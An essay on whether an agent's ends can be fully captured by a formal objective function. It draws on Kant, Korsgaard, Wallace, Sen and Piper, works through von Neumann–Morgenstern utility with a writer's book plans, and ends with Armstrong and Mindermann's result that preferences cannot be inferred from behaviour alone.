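# Whether an Agent's Ends Can Be Fully Captured by a Formal Objective Function

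## Willing an end, wishing for it and attaining it

Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent as maximising an objective function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. Whether such a function can fully capture an agent's ends, the results, activities or standards for the sake of which it acts, depends partly on what it is to will an end. In *On Moral Principles*, an extract from his 1785 *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, the philosopher Immanuel Kant distinguishes willing an end from merely wanting it. He asks how a rule of skill, which tells someone what to do to get a given result, can bind anyone. Such a rule can be sound whether or not the result is good, and in this respect Kant treats a physician's prescriptions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing one as equal. He answers that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that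 are within his power, so far as reason decides his conduct.

Kant calls this proposition analytic, which means that its predicate only states what its subject already contains, as "unmarried" does for "bachelor". To will a result is to think of it as something that I shall bring about, and so to think of myself as its cause. A person causes things by using means, so willing an end already includes the thought of using means. But I need experience or mathematics to learn which means will work. For example, I can learn only from geometry that the reliable way to bisect a line is to draw two intersecting arcs from its ends. Once I know that, fully willing the bisection includes willing the arcs.

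A wish has no such structure. Someone who wants a dry day for a picnic thinks of the weather, not of anything she will do about it. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, gives the example of wanting global warming to stop immediately while believing that this is impossible. A person with that belief can still want it to stop immediately, but she could not intend it. A person can also want something very strongly and do nothing about it without being irrational, whereas someone who has decided on an end but does not take the necessary means has made some mistake.

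In a borderline case, people sometimes settle on an end before they see any way to attain it. *How We Can Be Free* (Korsgaard, 2024) describes their policy as doing whatever they legitimately can, if only they knew what. Kant elsewhere used the word "wish" for the object of this indefinite kind of volition. Here "wishing" has its ordinary sense of wanting without commitment, so these people already will the end and lack only the means.

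The contrast between willing an end and wishing for it bears on objective functions. Two residents might both rank a clean river above every other state of their neighbourhood, but one spends her Saturdays collecting water samples and writing to the factory upstream, while the other only hopes. A defender of the objective function will answer that their numbers must differ, because the hopeful resident must value her free Saturdays more than the improvement in the river's chances that sampling would bring. That is often true. But she may agree that the river is worth the Saturdays and still not have decided to do anything, and assigning the river a higher number would not amount to deciding.

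### A commitment that one can fail to honour

People often seem to will an end and neglect the known means, which should be impossible if willing the means is part of willing the end. In *The Myth of Egoism*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1999) argues that such failure must be possible, because a principle nobody can break is not a norm. Her opponent holds that people always do what they believe will get them what they really want, so anyone who seems to fall short either has a false belief or never wanted the end. Some cases do fit this view. A woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has made a mistake of fact, and nothing is wrong with her will. But if every failure were like hers, telling a man with a bad tooth that he ought to see a dentist would only predict what he would do if he were better informed, much like saying that someone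 who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. Nor is a regularity in human motives a requirement of reason. If people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, to use Korsgaard's example, nobody would infer that reason demands it.

*Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the same worry with Saint-Exupéry's king, who commands people to do only what they would do anyway. Some critics think that the requirements in theories that ground all reasons in the agent's own desires are like this king's commands.

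Korsgaard compares willing with speaking a language. Following English grammar is part of speaking English, so the rules of grammar both describe the activity and set its standard. Similarly, taking the means to an end is part of willing it, though an attempt at willing can still fall short, as Korsgaard adds in her later paper. Her main example is addiction. She argues that addiction damages the addict's power to direct himself, so he takes the drug. To hide this failure from himself, he then tells himself that taking it just this once does no harm. Her opponent supposes instead that craving clouds the addict's judgement until he believes the drug will make him happy, and that he then acts sensibly on this false belief.

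If she is right, nobody can tell what a person's ends are from conduct alone. Suppose a woman resolves to train for a race and stays in bed. If staying in bed proved that she had never willed to train, nobody could will to train and then fail to do it. Her strongest desire doesn't show what she willed either, because at seven in the morning that desire is for sleep. An analyst who fits an objective function to her choices will rank sleep above the race. The usual fix is to treat some choices as errors and exclude them from the fit. But somebody has to decide which choices were errors, and the mornings in bed are equally consistent with a woman who prefers sleep and a woman who is failing at what she set out to do. To choose between these explanations, the analyst needs to know what she had committed herself to, which the function was supposed to reveal.

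Korsgaard also denies that maximising is a neutral way of combining the ends a person already has. The instrumental principle, which requires taking the necessary means to the ends one wills, does not cover what to do when ends conflict. It does not require anyone to prefer the greatest total satisfaction of her desires to the satisfaction of one of them. A very strong desire may have to be sacrificed for the sake of the total, and the person who has it can reasonably ask why. Korsgaard concludes that "maximum satisfaction" is a substantive view of what is good for a person and needs its own defence. Her argument is aimed at egoism about desires, and a theorist who uses numbers only to record preferences the agent has already settled can avoid it. It does count against anyone who starts from a list of weighted ends and treats the agent as already committed to the weighted sum.

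Philosophers still disagree about why the instrumental principle binds agents. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (Korsgaard 2008, first published in 1997) argues that rationalists cannot explain how the principle motivates anyone and that empiricists cannot explain how it guides anyone. Korsgaard grounds the principle in the agent's autonomy, and argues that there can be no requirement to take the means to one's ends unless some ends are themselves required.

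### Commitment without approval

Wallace agrees that willing an end is a commitment but denies that it includes approval. His evidence is a talent he calls cleverness. A man decides at midnight, against his better judgement, to get a bottle of rum, and he tracks down the one shop in town that will sell it to him. If he were set on the rum but did not bother to go to the only open shop, he would be making a mistake about means and ends, on top of the mistake of wanting rum at midnight. Wallace therefore applies the instrumental principle to the ends a person has chosen, rather than to those she desires or judges best. Desire alone does not require her to do anything, and someone who acts against her own judgement has chosen the wrong end, which is a different fault from neglecting the means to it.

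The man's judgment of what is most worth having therefore cannot supply the objective function either. A modeller who had given up on conduct and desire might ask him for that judgment and assign the numbers accordingly. The resulting function would rank a sober night first and miss the end he pursues in everything he does between midnight and one o'clock.

To explain how the principle can bind a man without giving him a reason to buy the rum, Wallace borrows an idea from the philosopher John Broome about the scope of the word "ought". Let E stand for intending the end, B for believing that a certain means is necessary to it, and M for intending that means. On the narrow-scope reading, the requirement is (E ∧ B) → Ought(M), meaning that if you have the end and the belief, you ought to intend the means. On the wide-scope reading, it is Ought((E ∧ B) → M), meaning that you ought not to combine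 the end and the belief with a failure to intend the means. Given the facts about the man, the narrow version implies that he ought to buy the rum, while the wide version implies only that he has to change something, which he can do by giving up the end. Wallace models this on the way logic constrains belief. Someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, need not come to believe q, since she may do better to give up p.

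The wide-scope reading handles hard cases better. Lee (2018), in *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, points out that the narrow reading would require a would-be killer to intend to use the saw beside him. But the wide reading is awkward as an interpretation of Kant. On that reading, the requirement applies to every agent whatever her ends, which makes it categorical by Kant's definition, and Kant recognised only one categorical imperative, the moral law. Korsgaard accepts part of this consequence. She thinks the general principle of taking the means to one's ends is not hypothetical, since it holds for all rational beings without condition.

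Lee concludes that the "ought" does not belong in Kant's sentence, and that Kant was only describing what willing is. On this reading, a person who wills an end wills to do whatever is necessary to bring it about. She can fail to will a particular step if she does not know it is necessary, but once she knows, willing the end and willing the step are the same thing. Someone who says that he shall build muscle, that only exercise will do it, and that he shall not exercise shows that he does not will to build muscle. The only possible failure here is in finding out what the means are, which is the role of reason.

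The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to infer ends from behaviour. If Kant's view, as Lee reads it, is right, we can infer what people will from their conduct and beliefs, because someone who knows the means to an end but doesn't take them does not will that end. This is close to what someone modelling an agent with an objective function would want. The view also describes long-standing neglect rather well. A man who has said for eleven years that he is going to exercise, but hasn't, probably only wishes he were fit. The view handles short lapses badly. It implies that a woman who has trained for a race for months, stays in bed one Tuesday and trains again on Wednesday stopped willing the race for a day. Korsgaard's account handles this case better, since it is more natural to think that she willed the race throughout and failed once.

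### Willing without attaining, and attaining without willing

Kant carefully limited his analytic claim to the act of will and left the realisation of its object to depend on how the world works. An agent can will an end without attaining it, or can see something come about without having willed it.

In the simplest case, an agent wills an end and fails to attain it. A surgeon operates correctly and the patient dies, while a surgeon in another hospital neglects a similar patient, who also dies. Scoring only the final outcome gives both surgeons the same score. This should not trouble a defender of objective functions much, because decision theorists judge a choice by its expected value, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. The careful surgeon's choice had the higher expected value, so this measure already distinguishes trying well from succeeding.

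Luck is harder for an objective function to accommodate. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who sets out to kill his uncle for an inheritance. The plan agitates him so much that he drives badly and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The nephew killed his uncle, and his intention was among the causes, but he did not carry out that intention. A function that scores the uncle's death reaches its maximum, and so does one that scores "the nephew causes the uncle's death". Both omit the requirement that the death come about by the nephew's following his plan.

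Sometimes another person attains an agent's end for her. Suppose a woman owes her sister money, and their uncle quietly pays the debt. If the woman's end was that her sister should have the money back, he has attained it for her, and she has nothing left to do. If her end was to repay her sister herself, he has prevented her from attaining it. People often have ends of the second kind without noticing, because usually the money is returned only if they repay it themselves.

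In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while their bodies floated in a tank. Most readers decline to plug in, and one reason Nozick offers is that people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. He then added a result machine, which would produce in the world whatever results a person would have produced, such as a finished novel or a benefit to friends. Nozick was disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them. The two examples count against any objective function that scores only how a life feels or only how the world ends up. The intuition deserves some caution as evidence of what people will. When Felipe De Brigard asked students in a 2010 study to suppose that they were already in an experience machine and could leave, roughly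 half chose to stay, which suggests that attachment to one's present life explains part of the usual reluctance to plug in.

Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could drop it in by hand, and a marathon runner could take a taxi to the finish. The state the player aims at has little worth apart from the permitted way of reaching it, so an objective function that scores only whether the ball is in the hole omits nearly everything the golfer cares about.

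C. Thi Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) distinguishes players who struggle in order to win from "striving players", who temporarily take up the goal of winning in order to have the struggle. His best evidence is what he calls "stupid games", such as Twister, where falling over is the fun part, but only for people who are trying to stay up. During play, the player has to care most about the outcome, even though it hardly matters to her ultimate purpose.

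Unlike all of these, friendship has no point at which it is complete. A friendship that lasts until a death has not fallen short of some further state, so a score based on how things stand at the end would measure the wrong thing. Adding up a score over the years is better, but it raises a difficulty about motive. In a 1976 article on modern ethical theories, Michael Stocker imagined a patient who is disappointed to learn that a visitor came out of duty. The patient would be no happier to learn that the visitor came because the visit raised a total. Friends act for each other's sake, and a visitor who is tracking a total has a different end from theirs, even if he visits on the same days as a friend would.

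### Scoring the whole history

The best reply in defense of objective functions is that these cases count only against functions that score final states. A function can instead score histories, meaning whole sequences of an agent's observations and actions, so that its ranking depends on who did what, in what order and by what method. It can then rank histories in which the golfer uses her clubs, the woman repays her own debt and the friend keeps visiting above histories that reach the same final states by other means.

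This works for golf and the debt, but the experience machine shows a limit. A history contains what the agent observes and does, and a good enough machine supplies the same observations in response to the same attempted actions. If somebody puts a woman into the tank while she sleeps, her history from then on may match, step for step, that of a woman who really writes the novel. Any function over the two histories must give them the same score. It can penalise choosing to plug in, since that choice is a step in the history, but she made no such choice. To separate the two cases, the defender has to move to histories of the world, which include facts the agent will never observe. This is legitimate, but it means ranking things to which the agent has no access. A separate worry is that functions over histories are flexible enough to fit any behaviour.

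Suppose a function scores histories of a game of Twister by how much fun the player has. The best histories are those in which she tries hard to stay up and eventually falls. The function ranks these histories correctly, but if she chose each move by asking which would bring about the most enjoyable fall, she would ruin the game. She does better to adopt the goal of staying up and forget the rest until the game is over. Adopting that goal is a means like any other, as a defender can point out, but while the game lasts, she wills to stay up. The case is consistent with the representation claim, that some function ranks her options as she does. But defending the identity claim, that what she wills is nothing over and above making that function's value high, requires at least a second function for the duration of play and an account of how she passes from one to the other.

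The most tempting repair is to put the agent into the outcome, by scoring "I bring it about that the river is clean" instead of "the river is clean". For two reasons, this only seems to supply what Kant found in willing, the thought of oneself as cause.

A person can want to bring something about themselves and still only be wishing for it. Many people who have never written a page, and have no plans to, want to write a novel themselves; a ghost-written one would be worthless to them. The content of their want includes them as the agent, but that brings them no closer to willing it. Adding "I bring it about" to the content a second time would not turn the wish into a volition either, since a person can also merely wish that they would bring themselves to bring it about.

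People who will a result often don't care whether they are the ones who produce it. A doctor treating a sick child wills the child's recovery and thinks of herself as its cause, because she is the one prescribing, but she steps aside when a better specialist arrives. If her end had been "that I cure the child", she would have had something to lose by stepping aside. A doctor whose objective function rewarded her own causal role would be vain. This doctor sees the recovery as something for her to bring about, but her own role is not part of what she values.

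A defender may concede this and reply that the objective function is only half of the model. The other half is the agent that searches for the best available option and takes it, and commitment belongs to that half. The concession is reasonable, but it changes what the identity claim can mean. Without an agent acting on it, the function is only a ranking. The identity claim refers to *making* the function's value high, and "making" already implies willing. So the function at best supplies the object of the will, and the rest of the agent has to supply whatever turns that object into an end that somebody pursues.

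### Logics of willing and intention

Some writers have tried to formalise that remainder directly, without numbers. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a logic for artificial moral agents, programs that could work out for themselves whether an action is permissible. Its central operator is Wills(a, φ), which means that the agent a wills the truth of the sentence φ. Three rules give the operator its meaning:

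- Consistency: from Wills(a, φ), infer ¬Wills(a, ¬φ). Whoever wills something does not will its opposite.
- Closure under entailment: from φ → ψ, infer Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ). Whoever wills something wills what follows from it.
- Necessities of the will: willing anything requires certain facts to hold. Olson specifies one, that the agent is alive.

Another operator, For(φ₁, φ₂), represents doing φ₁ for the purpose of φ₂. It implies that the agent does φ₁, that she wills φ₂, and that φ₁ causes φ₂.

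Olson uses these rules to test plans of action by Kant's formula of universal law, which permits acting only on a principle that one can at the same time will as a law for everyone. In his leading example, Karli plans to get travel money from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The universal version of her plan is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. Olson adds three background facts: at least one other person wills to have travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other party believes it, and people believe such promises only where nobody makes false ones. If Karli wills the universal law, it follows that she wills a world in which her promise does not bring her the money. But in willing her own plan, she wills that it does. This is a contradiction, so the plan is impermissible. Olson reaches this result without assigning numbers to outcomes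 or having Karli maximise anything, so a theory of willing can evidently be formal without containing an objective function.

The consistency rule is plausible for willing but would be absurd for wishing, since people wish for incompatible things every day. The closure rule is more doubtful, and an example from Wallace tests it well. He intends to reach his eleven o'clock class, which requires him to set off in the car before half past ten and to crush a great many of the acorns that litter the street at that time of year. He foresees both, and the closure rule implies that he wills both. He does intend to set off, but it would be odd to suggest that reason also requires him to intend to crush the acorns.

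Olson's closure rule, as written, has a worse consequence, because his proofs apply it to ordinary facts about the world, such as when people believe promises. Let φ be any false sentence, such as "Karli has travel money". In classical logic a conditional with a false first part counts as true, so φ → ¬φ holds. By closure, if Karli wills φ she also wills ¬φ, and by consistency, if she wills φ she does not will ¬φ. She therefore does not will φ, which means she can will to have the money only if she already has it. The rules for acting on a purpose also leave no room for failure. If φ₁ is done for φ₂, then the agent does φ₁ and φ₁ causes φ₂, so φ₂ comes true, and nobody ever acts for a purpose and fails. Olson's explanation in words is more careful, since he writes that a rational agent must *take* her action to be a cause of her purpose, but the formal rule omits this qualification.

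One repair is to limit closure to truths of logic. This would block the derivation, but it would also block the proof about false promises, which relies on background facts. Another is to limit closure to causal laws that the agent believes and to distinguish the present from the future. This would probably save the proof, but the problem with the acorns would remain, because the driver knows about them.

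Kant's own principle is narrower, since it extends willing only to the indispensable means to an end and not to everything else that follows from it. The difficulty is distinguishing a means from a side effect. Broome analyses intending as being set to make a proposition true. According to Wallace, Broome replies to the acorn example that the driver is set to make both propositions true but need intend only the one that is necessary as a means. Wallace objects that this leaves both "means" and "intend" unexplained. He distinguishes the two cases by arguing that to intend an end, one must believe it possible. Suppose the driver believes that he can arrive only if he sets off by half past ten, that he will set off only if he intends to, and that he has no such intention. These beliefs conflict with his belief that he can arrive. Not intending to crush the acorns creates no such conflict, because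 the car will crush them whether he intends it or not.

A defender of objective functions can also draw this line if the agent has a model of causes as well. The drive would have the same expected value if there were no acorns to crush, but that value would fall sharply without the car. The agent can therefore work out which consequences it needs and which it merely expects. The objective function alone does not contain that information, because it scores the whole outcome, in which the journey and the crushed acorns are both things that happened.

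Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque treated side effects differently in "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990), an artificial intelligence paper that drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of plans. In their logic, an agent chooses among possible courses of events compatible with its beliefs, and its goals are whatever holds in all the courses it has chosen. Goals in this thin sense include the foreseen consequences of what the agent chooses. Their example is a patient from before anaesthetics who goes to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. Every course he has chosen contains pain, so pain is one of his goals.

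Intention also requires persistence. An agent has a *persistent* goal that p when it believes that p is false now, has chosen courses of events in which p becomes true later, and will not give the goal up before it believes either that p has come true or that p never will. An agent intends an action when it has the persistent goal of having done it and of having believed just beforehand that it was about to do it. The condition about belief rules out accidental success. The patient's filling can be a persistent goal, but his pain is not, because he would gladly give it up on hearing that someone had discovered ether, without believing that he had already suffered it or that he never could.

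Read strictly, the definition describes a fanatic, who abandons an end only after attaining it or losing hope of attaining it, and never because pursuing it has become more burdensome. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a version in which the goal depends on a further condition, such as the agent's reason for adopting it, and the agent can drop the goal if it no longer believes that the condition holds. The agent can then give up the end instead of taking the means, as the wide-scope reading allows.

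Two of their agents could choose the same courses of events today, and so share every goal in the thin sense, yet differ in what they intend, because persistence concerns what would make each of them give up a goal. One could try to encode this difference in an objective function over histories by penalizing giving up, but an agent built that way would keep its goal to avoid the penalty, whereas the patient keeps his because he is having his tooth filled.

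## Utility functions and what they represent

The main mathematical support for describing agents by objective functions is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It applies to an agent who compares gambles, where a gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If her preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions, there is a function, which economists call a utility function, that assigns a number to each outcome such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of that function.

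Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the theorem for gambles over histories. They write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B when she is indifferent between them. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. She can compare any two gambles, though she may be indifferent between them.
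- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: for any C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third gamble into both options does not change which she prefers.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p. Some mixture of the better and the worse gamble is exactly as good to her as the middle one.

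An agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a function u with two properties. First, the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Second, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a writer, Ana, has a contract for a book. She would most like to deliver a good book late, then a mediocre book on time, and would least like to deliver no book. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To find the utility of the mediocre book, we offer her a choice between the mediocre book for certain and a gamble that yields either the good book or no book, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 60% chance of the good book and a 40% chance of no book, the mediocre book has a utility of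 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Now Ana has to choose between two plans. If she rewrites the manuscript from scratch, she has a 50% chance of a good book late, a 30% chance of a mediocre book on time and a 20% chance of no book. If she polishes her current draft, the chances are 20%, 75% and 5%. Rewriting has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68, and polishing has 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65, so she prefers to rewrite if she satisfies the axioms. This sum is the right one because the independence axiom lets us replace the mediocre book, in any plan, with the 60/40 gamble that she likes equally well. Each plan then becomes a gamble between a good book and no book, with a 68% chance of the good book if she rewrites and 65% if she polishes.

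The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 50 and add 20, the three outcomes score 70, 50 and 20, and the plans score 54 and 52.5. Ana still prefers to rewrite. According to the theorem, all the functions that fit her preferences differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. We therefore cannot meaningfully call one outcome twice as good as another or compare Ana's numbers with her editor's. But a change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can produce a function that no longer fits her preferences. Taking square roots gives 1, 0.77 and 0, which ranks polishing above rewriting, by 0.78 to 0.73.

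People often break the axioms. In a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, many people prefer a certain one million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of one million, which the second choice replaces with an 89% chance of nothing. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain million to also prefer the 11% chance of one million. People also disagree about which answers are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Defenders of the axioms usually treat them as a standard that people ought to meet.

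### What the numbers add to the preferences

We learned that the mediocre book was worth 0.6 by asking Ana which gambles she would take. The theorem derives a utility function from preferences, so it supports the representation claim for any agent who satisfies the axioms. It has no bearing on the identity claim, because Ana can have these preferences without aiming for a high value of u or even knowing about it. It also doesn't support the specification claim, that someone could write the function down completely before the agent acts, because it assumes she already has a preference about every gamble anyone might offer her.

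What the 0.6 measures depends on how one understands utility. Realists take utility to be a quantity in the agent, such as pleasure or strength of desire, that exists before her preferences and explains them. Constructivists take it to be a summary of her preferences that explains nothing by itself. Hoffmann (2009), in *The Role of the Instrumental Principle in Economic Explanations*, traces how economists moved from the realist view to the constructivist one. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure. Neoclassical economists dropped the moral theory and used utility to explain a person's behaviour by her own preferences. Contemporary economists often go further and identify those preferences with the choices she would make.

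The realist reading would support the identity claim if people pursued this inner quantity, but the theorem cannot show that they do. Ana might get nine tenths as much pleasure from the mediocre book as from the good one and still be indifferent between that book for certain and a 60% chance of the good one, because she likes taking risks with her work. Her preferences would satisfy the axioms, but her utilities would not measure her pleasure.

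A constructivist avoids this problem but has trouble explaining actions. If preferences are only hypothetical choices, then "Ana rewrote the book because rewriting had more utility for her" just means that she chose what she would choose. Her editor wants to hear that she is after a good book and thinks the draft is beyond repair. Hoffmann argues that anyone who explains behaviour as rational action has to distinguish a person's means from her ends, and so has to rely on the instrumental principle.

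### A function for any behaviour

The axioms restrict an agent only once someone has specified what counts as an outcome. Suppose Ana pays a small fee to swap a novel for a volume of essays, another to swap the essays for a memoir, and a third to swap the memoir back for the novel. Her preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. But a theorist can redescribe the outcomes as "the essays in place of a novel", "the memoir in place of the essays" and so on. Under this description, Ana never faces the same outcome in two choices, so her preferences no longer form a cycle.

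The same method works for anything that behaves in a definite way. Given any rule that fixes what an agent does after each possible history, we can give a score of 1 to every history in which the agent has always followed the rule, and 0 to all others. An agent that follows the rule then always gets the highest possible score. This covers Ana's trades, a sleepwalker, and a stone whose rule is to lie still. Scoring whole histories instead of final states, the defence used for golf and the repaid debt, therefore makes the representation claim true of everything. But the resulting function contains no information beyond the behaviour. Nobody could use it to predict Ana's next trade, because they would have to know the trade to write the function down.

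Fine descriptions also make the theorem hard to apply, because its axioms require preferences between all gambles over the outcomes, including some that nobody could face. Ana would need a preference between having the essays in place of a novel and having the memoir in place of the essays, but no single choice could offer her both. John Broome has pressed this difficulty because choices can never reveal such preferences, and a constructivist can build preferences only from choices.

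In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper turns the triviality problem into a dilemma for the principle that agents always aim to maximise utility. If everyone has this end in every action, no action could count against the principle, which makes it vacuous. If some actions fail to serve that end, a theorist who still insists that everyone always has it is inconsistent.

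One way out is to treat maximising utility as a higher end that people use to organise their other ends, dropping those that require too much sacrifice. This seems to rule out some behaviour. For example, a gambler who puts winning the lottery above everything else, and so loses the means of achieving anything, has organised his ends badly. Piper tests the proposal on Sylvester, who is choosing between dentistry and poetry and also wants to make a lot of money. Sylvester decides that he would be happier overall as a rich dentist, but finds himself writing poems, going to readings and publishing a little magazine while his practice declines. He knows that he is giving up happiness, and already regrets the dental work and the cruises he will miss.

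A theorist could not easily deny that these are really Sylvester's actions, because publishing a magazine is clearly an action. She might say instead that poetry must have mattered more to him all along, or that he has reordered his ends. But if a person's ends are reordered to match whatever he does, he cannot fail to maximise. Appealing to unconscious desires has the same result, as Piper points out, because the neglected dental practice then becomes a means to some hidden end. Piper makes a related complaint about Herbert Simon's idea that people look for an option that is good enough. Simon let their standards fall when no option meets them, and Piper replies that such an agent could hardly ever be disappointed.

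Piper's explanation is that an end can rank lower in someone's ordering and still have a stronger hold on him. A constructivist will reject this, because she never tied the ranking to happiness and can put poetry first. Her answer accounts for Sylvester's case but gives up the claim that his ranking explains what he did. The dilemma therefore works against a universal principle meant to explain every action. It does less damage to the theorem, because Ana's trades do violate transitivity as long as the outcomes are just books. Piper likewise objects to the scope economists claim for the model but not to its use in market economics.

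### The last apple and the comfortable chair

Some sensible people's choices seem to fit a utility function only if the options are described more finely. In a 1993 article, the economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a basket but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Let x be taking nothing, y taking the original apple and z taking the additional one. From {x, y} she chooses x, and from {x, y, z} she chooses y. The first choice requires u(x) > u(y) and the second requires u(y) > u(x), so no utility function over these three options fits her choices. Menus can also carry information. A diner who settled for chicken at a restaurant that offered only steak and chicken may order steak at one that also serves frog's legs, because the frog's legs suggest that the kitchen is good.

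The obvious repair is to distinguish "taking the last apple" from "taking one of two apples", and it is a good one because the guest herself sees a difference. But it is the same kind of redescription as "the essays in place of a novel", so its defender needs a rule for when to allow it. One rule is to include every feature the agent relies on in deciding, such as whether an apple is the last one, and to leave out any verdict about whether taking it is permissible. This rule seems reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how the agent decides, which her choices alone do not reveal.

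Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that a suitably formulated theory of maximising can accommodate choices like these by letting preferences depend on how the choice comes about and who makes it. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, yet refuse to rush over and take it, even though he would end up in the same chair either way. A function can give the two ways of getting there different values, but according to Sen the regularities that standard models assume will then need significant changes.

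Sen also thinks that people sometimes act from commitment, which he distinguishes from sympathy. Someone who feels sympathy is better off when another person does well, whereas commitment can lead her to act in ways that reduce her own welfare. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* presents this as a challenge to the whole project of representing economic behaviour as utility maximisation.

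Economists usually reply that the ranking can include duties. A woman who keeps an expensive promise prefers keeping it to breaking it, and the theorem does not restrict where preferences come from. This reply succeeds as a defence of the representation claim. But if asked why she kept the promise, she will say that she had promised. Keeping it ranks high because she took the promise to bind her. To support the identity claim, economists would have to reverse this explanation and say that she kept the promise to get a higher value on the function.

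### Whether a maximum is a neutral summary

In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard argues that maximum satisfaction is a substantive conception of the good. Her argument depends on where the weights of desires come from, since each desire must be given a weight before anyone can maximise their satisfaction. Economists often speak of maximising the satisfaction of "interests" or "preferences", and Korsgaard thinks both words hide this step. Having an interest in something can already mean that reason favours it over the alternatives, which would make the advice to satisfy one's interests empty. "Preference" also implies a ranking, although the calculation was supposed to produce the ranking.

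The weights might reflect whatever the agent thinks important, including promises and friendships. Then she is only balancing her projects against each other, as any reasonable person must. Balancing need not mean adding up, because some of her reasons may be unconditional and some may always take priority over others. Alternatively, the weights might measure how intensely she desires each thing. A sum then makes sense, but the theory now includes the view that a person's good is getting what she most intensely wants. Korsgaard traces this view to the eighteenth-century British empiricists, and a person can reject it without being illogical.

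The weights cannot come from the feeling of satisfaction either. Korsgaard repeats a story that John Rawls used to tell his classes. A man is leaving for a war in which he may die, and the devil offers him a choice. Either his family will flourish but he will hear that they are miserable, or they will be miserable but he will hear that they flourish. He will forget making the choice. The man loves his family, so he should choose for them to flourish, although the other option would give him more satisfying news. He could not enjoy the good news unless he already cared about how they really are.

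This argument does not apply to the theorem, because the theorem's numbers only represent how Ana has already balanced her concerns. The resulting principle is therefore weak, since it requires only that she be consistent.

Even so, the axioms are not entirely neutral, because continuity rules out the strict priorities that Korsgaard mentions. Suppose Ana prefers a good book to a mediocre one but will not accept any chance, however small, of publishing plagiarised work. Then no mixture of the good book and plagiarism is exactly as good to her as the mediocre book, because the mixture is better if the chance of plagiarism is zero and worse if it is any higher. An ordered list of numbers could represent her preferences, with honesty compared first, but a single number cannot. Defenders answer that hardly anyone's priorities are so strict, since even Ana accepts a tiny risk of killing somebody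 when she drives to the library. This may be true of most people, but it is a claim about their ends that the theorem assumes and does not prove.

### Ends and errors in the same behaviour

Conduct alone could not show what the would-be runner who stayed in bed had willed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their result concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a computer infers a person's reward function from what she does. A reward function is a rule that scores each of her steps.

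"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner contains all her reasoning, good and bad. A pair fits her policy π if p(R) = π. Even an observer who knows π perfectly cannot infer R from it, because every reward function fits π when paired with a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

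An observer might hope to rule out silly pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that three silly pairs come out among the simplest:

- The planner always outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere. This agent has no ends at all.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. This agent is perfectly rational.
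- The planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. This agent gets everything wrong.

The second pair is the trivial function again, in different notation. These pairs are about as simple as a pair that fits can be, because any such pair contains enough information to work out π, and a program needs only a few more lines to build one of these from π. A realistic pair has to contain much more, because its planner must state the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can change how much she will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

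The worst result for the observer is that the same behavior also fits reversed ends. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair in which R has its sign reversed and the planner reverses it back before planning. These reversals take almost no extra code, so the observer cannot use simplicity to distinguish a woman who wants to run the race and plans imperfectly from one who wants to avoid it but plans, just as imperfectly, as if she wanted to run it.

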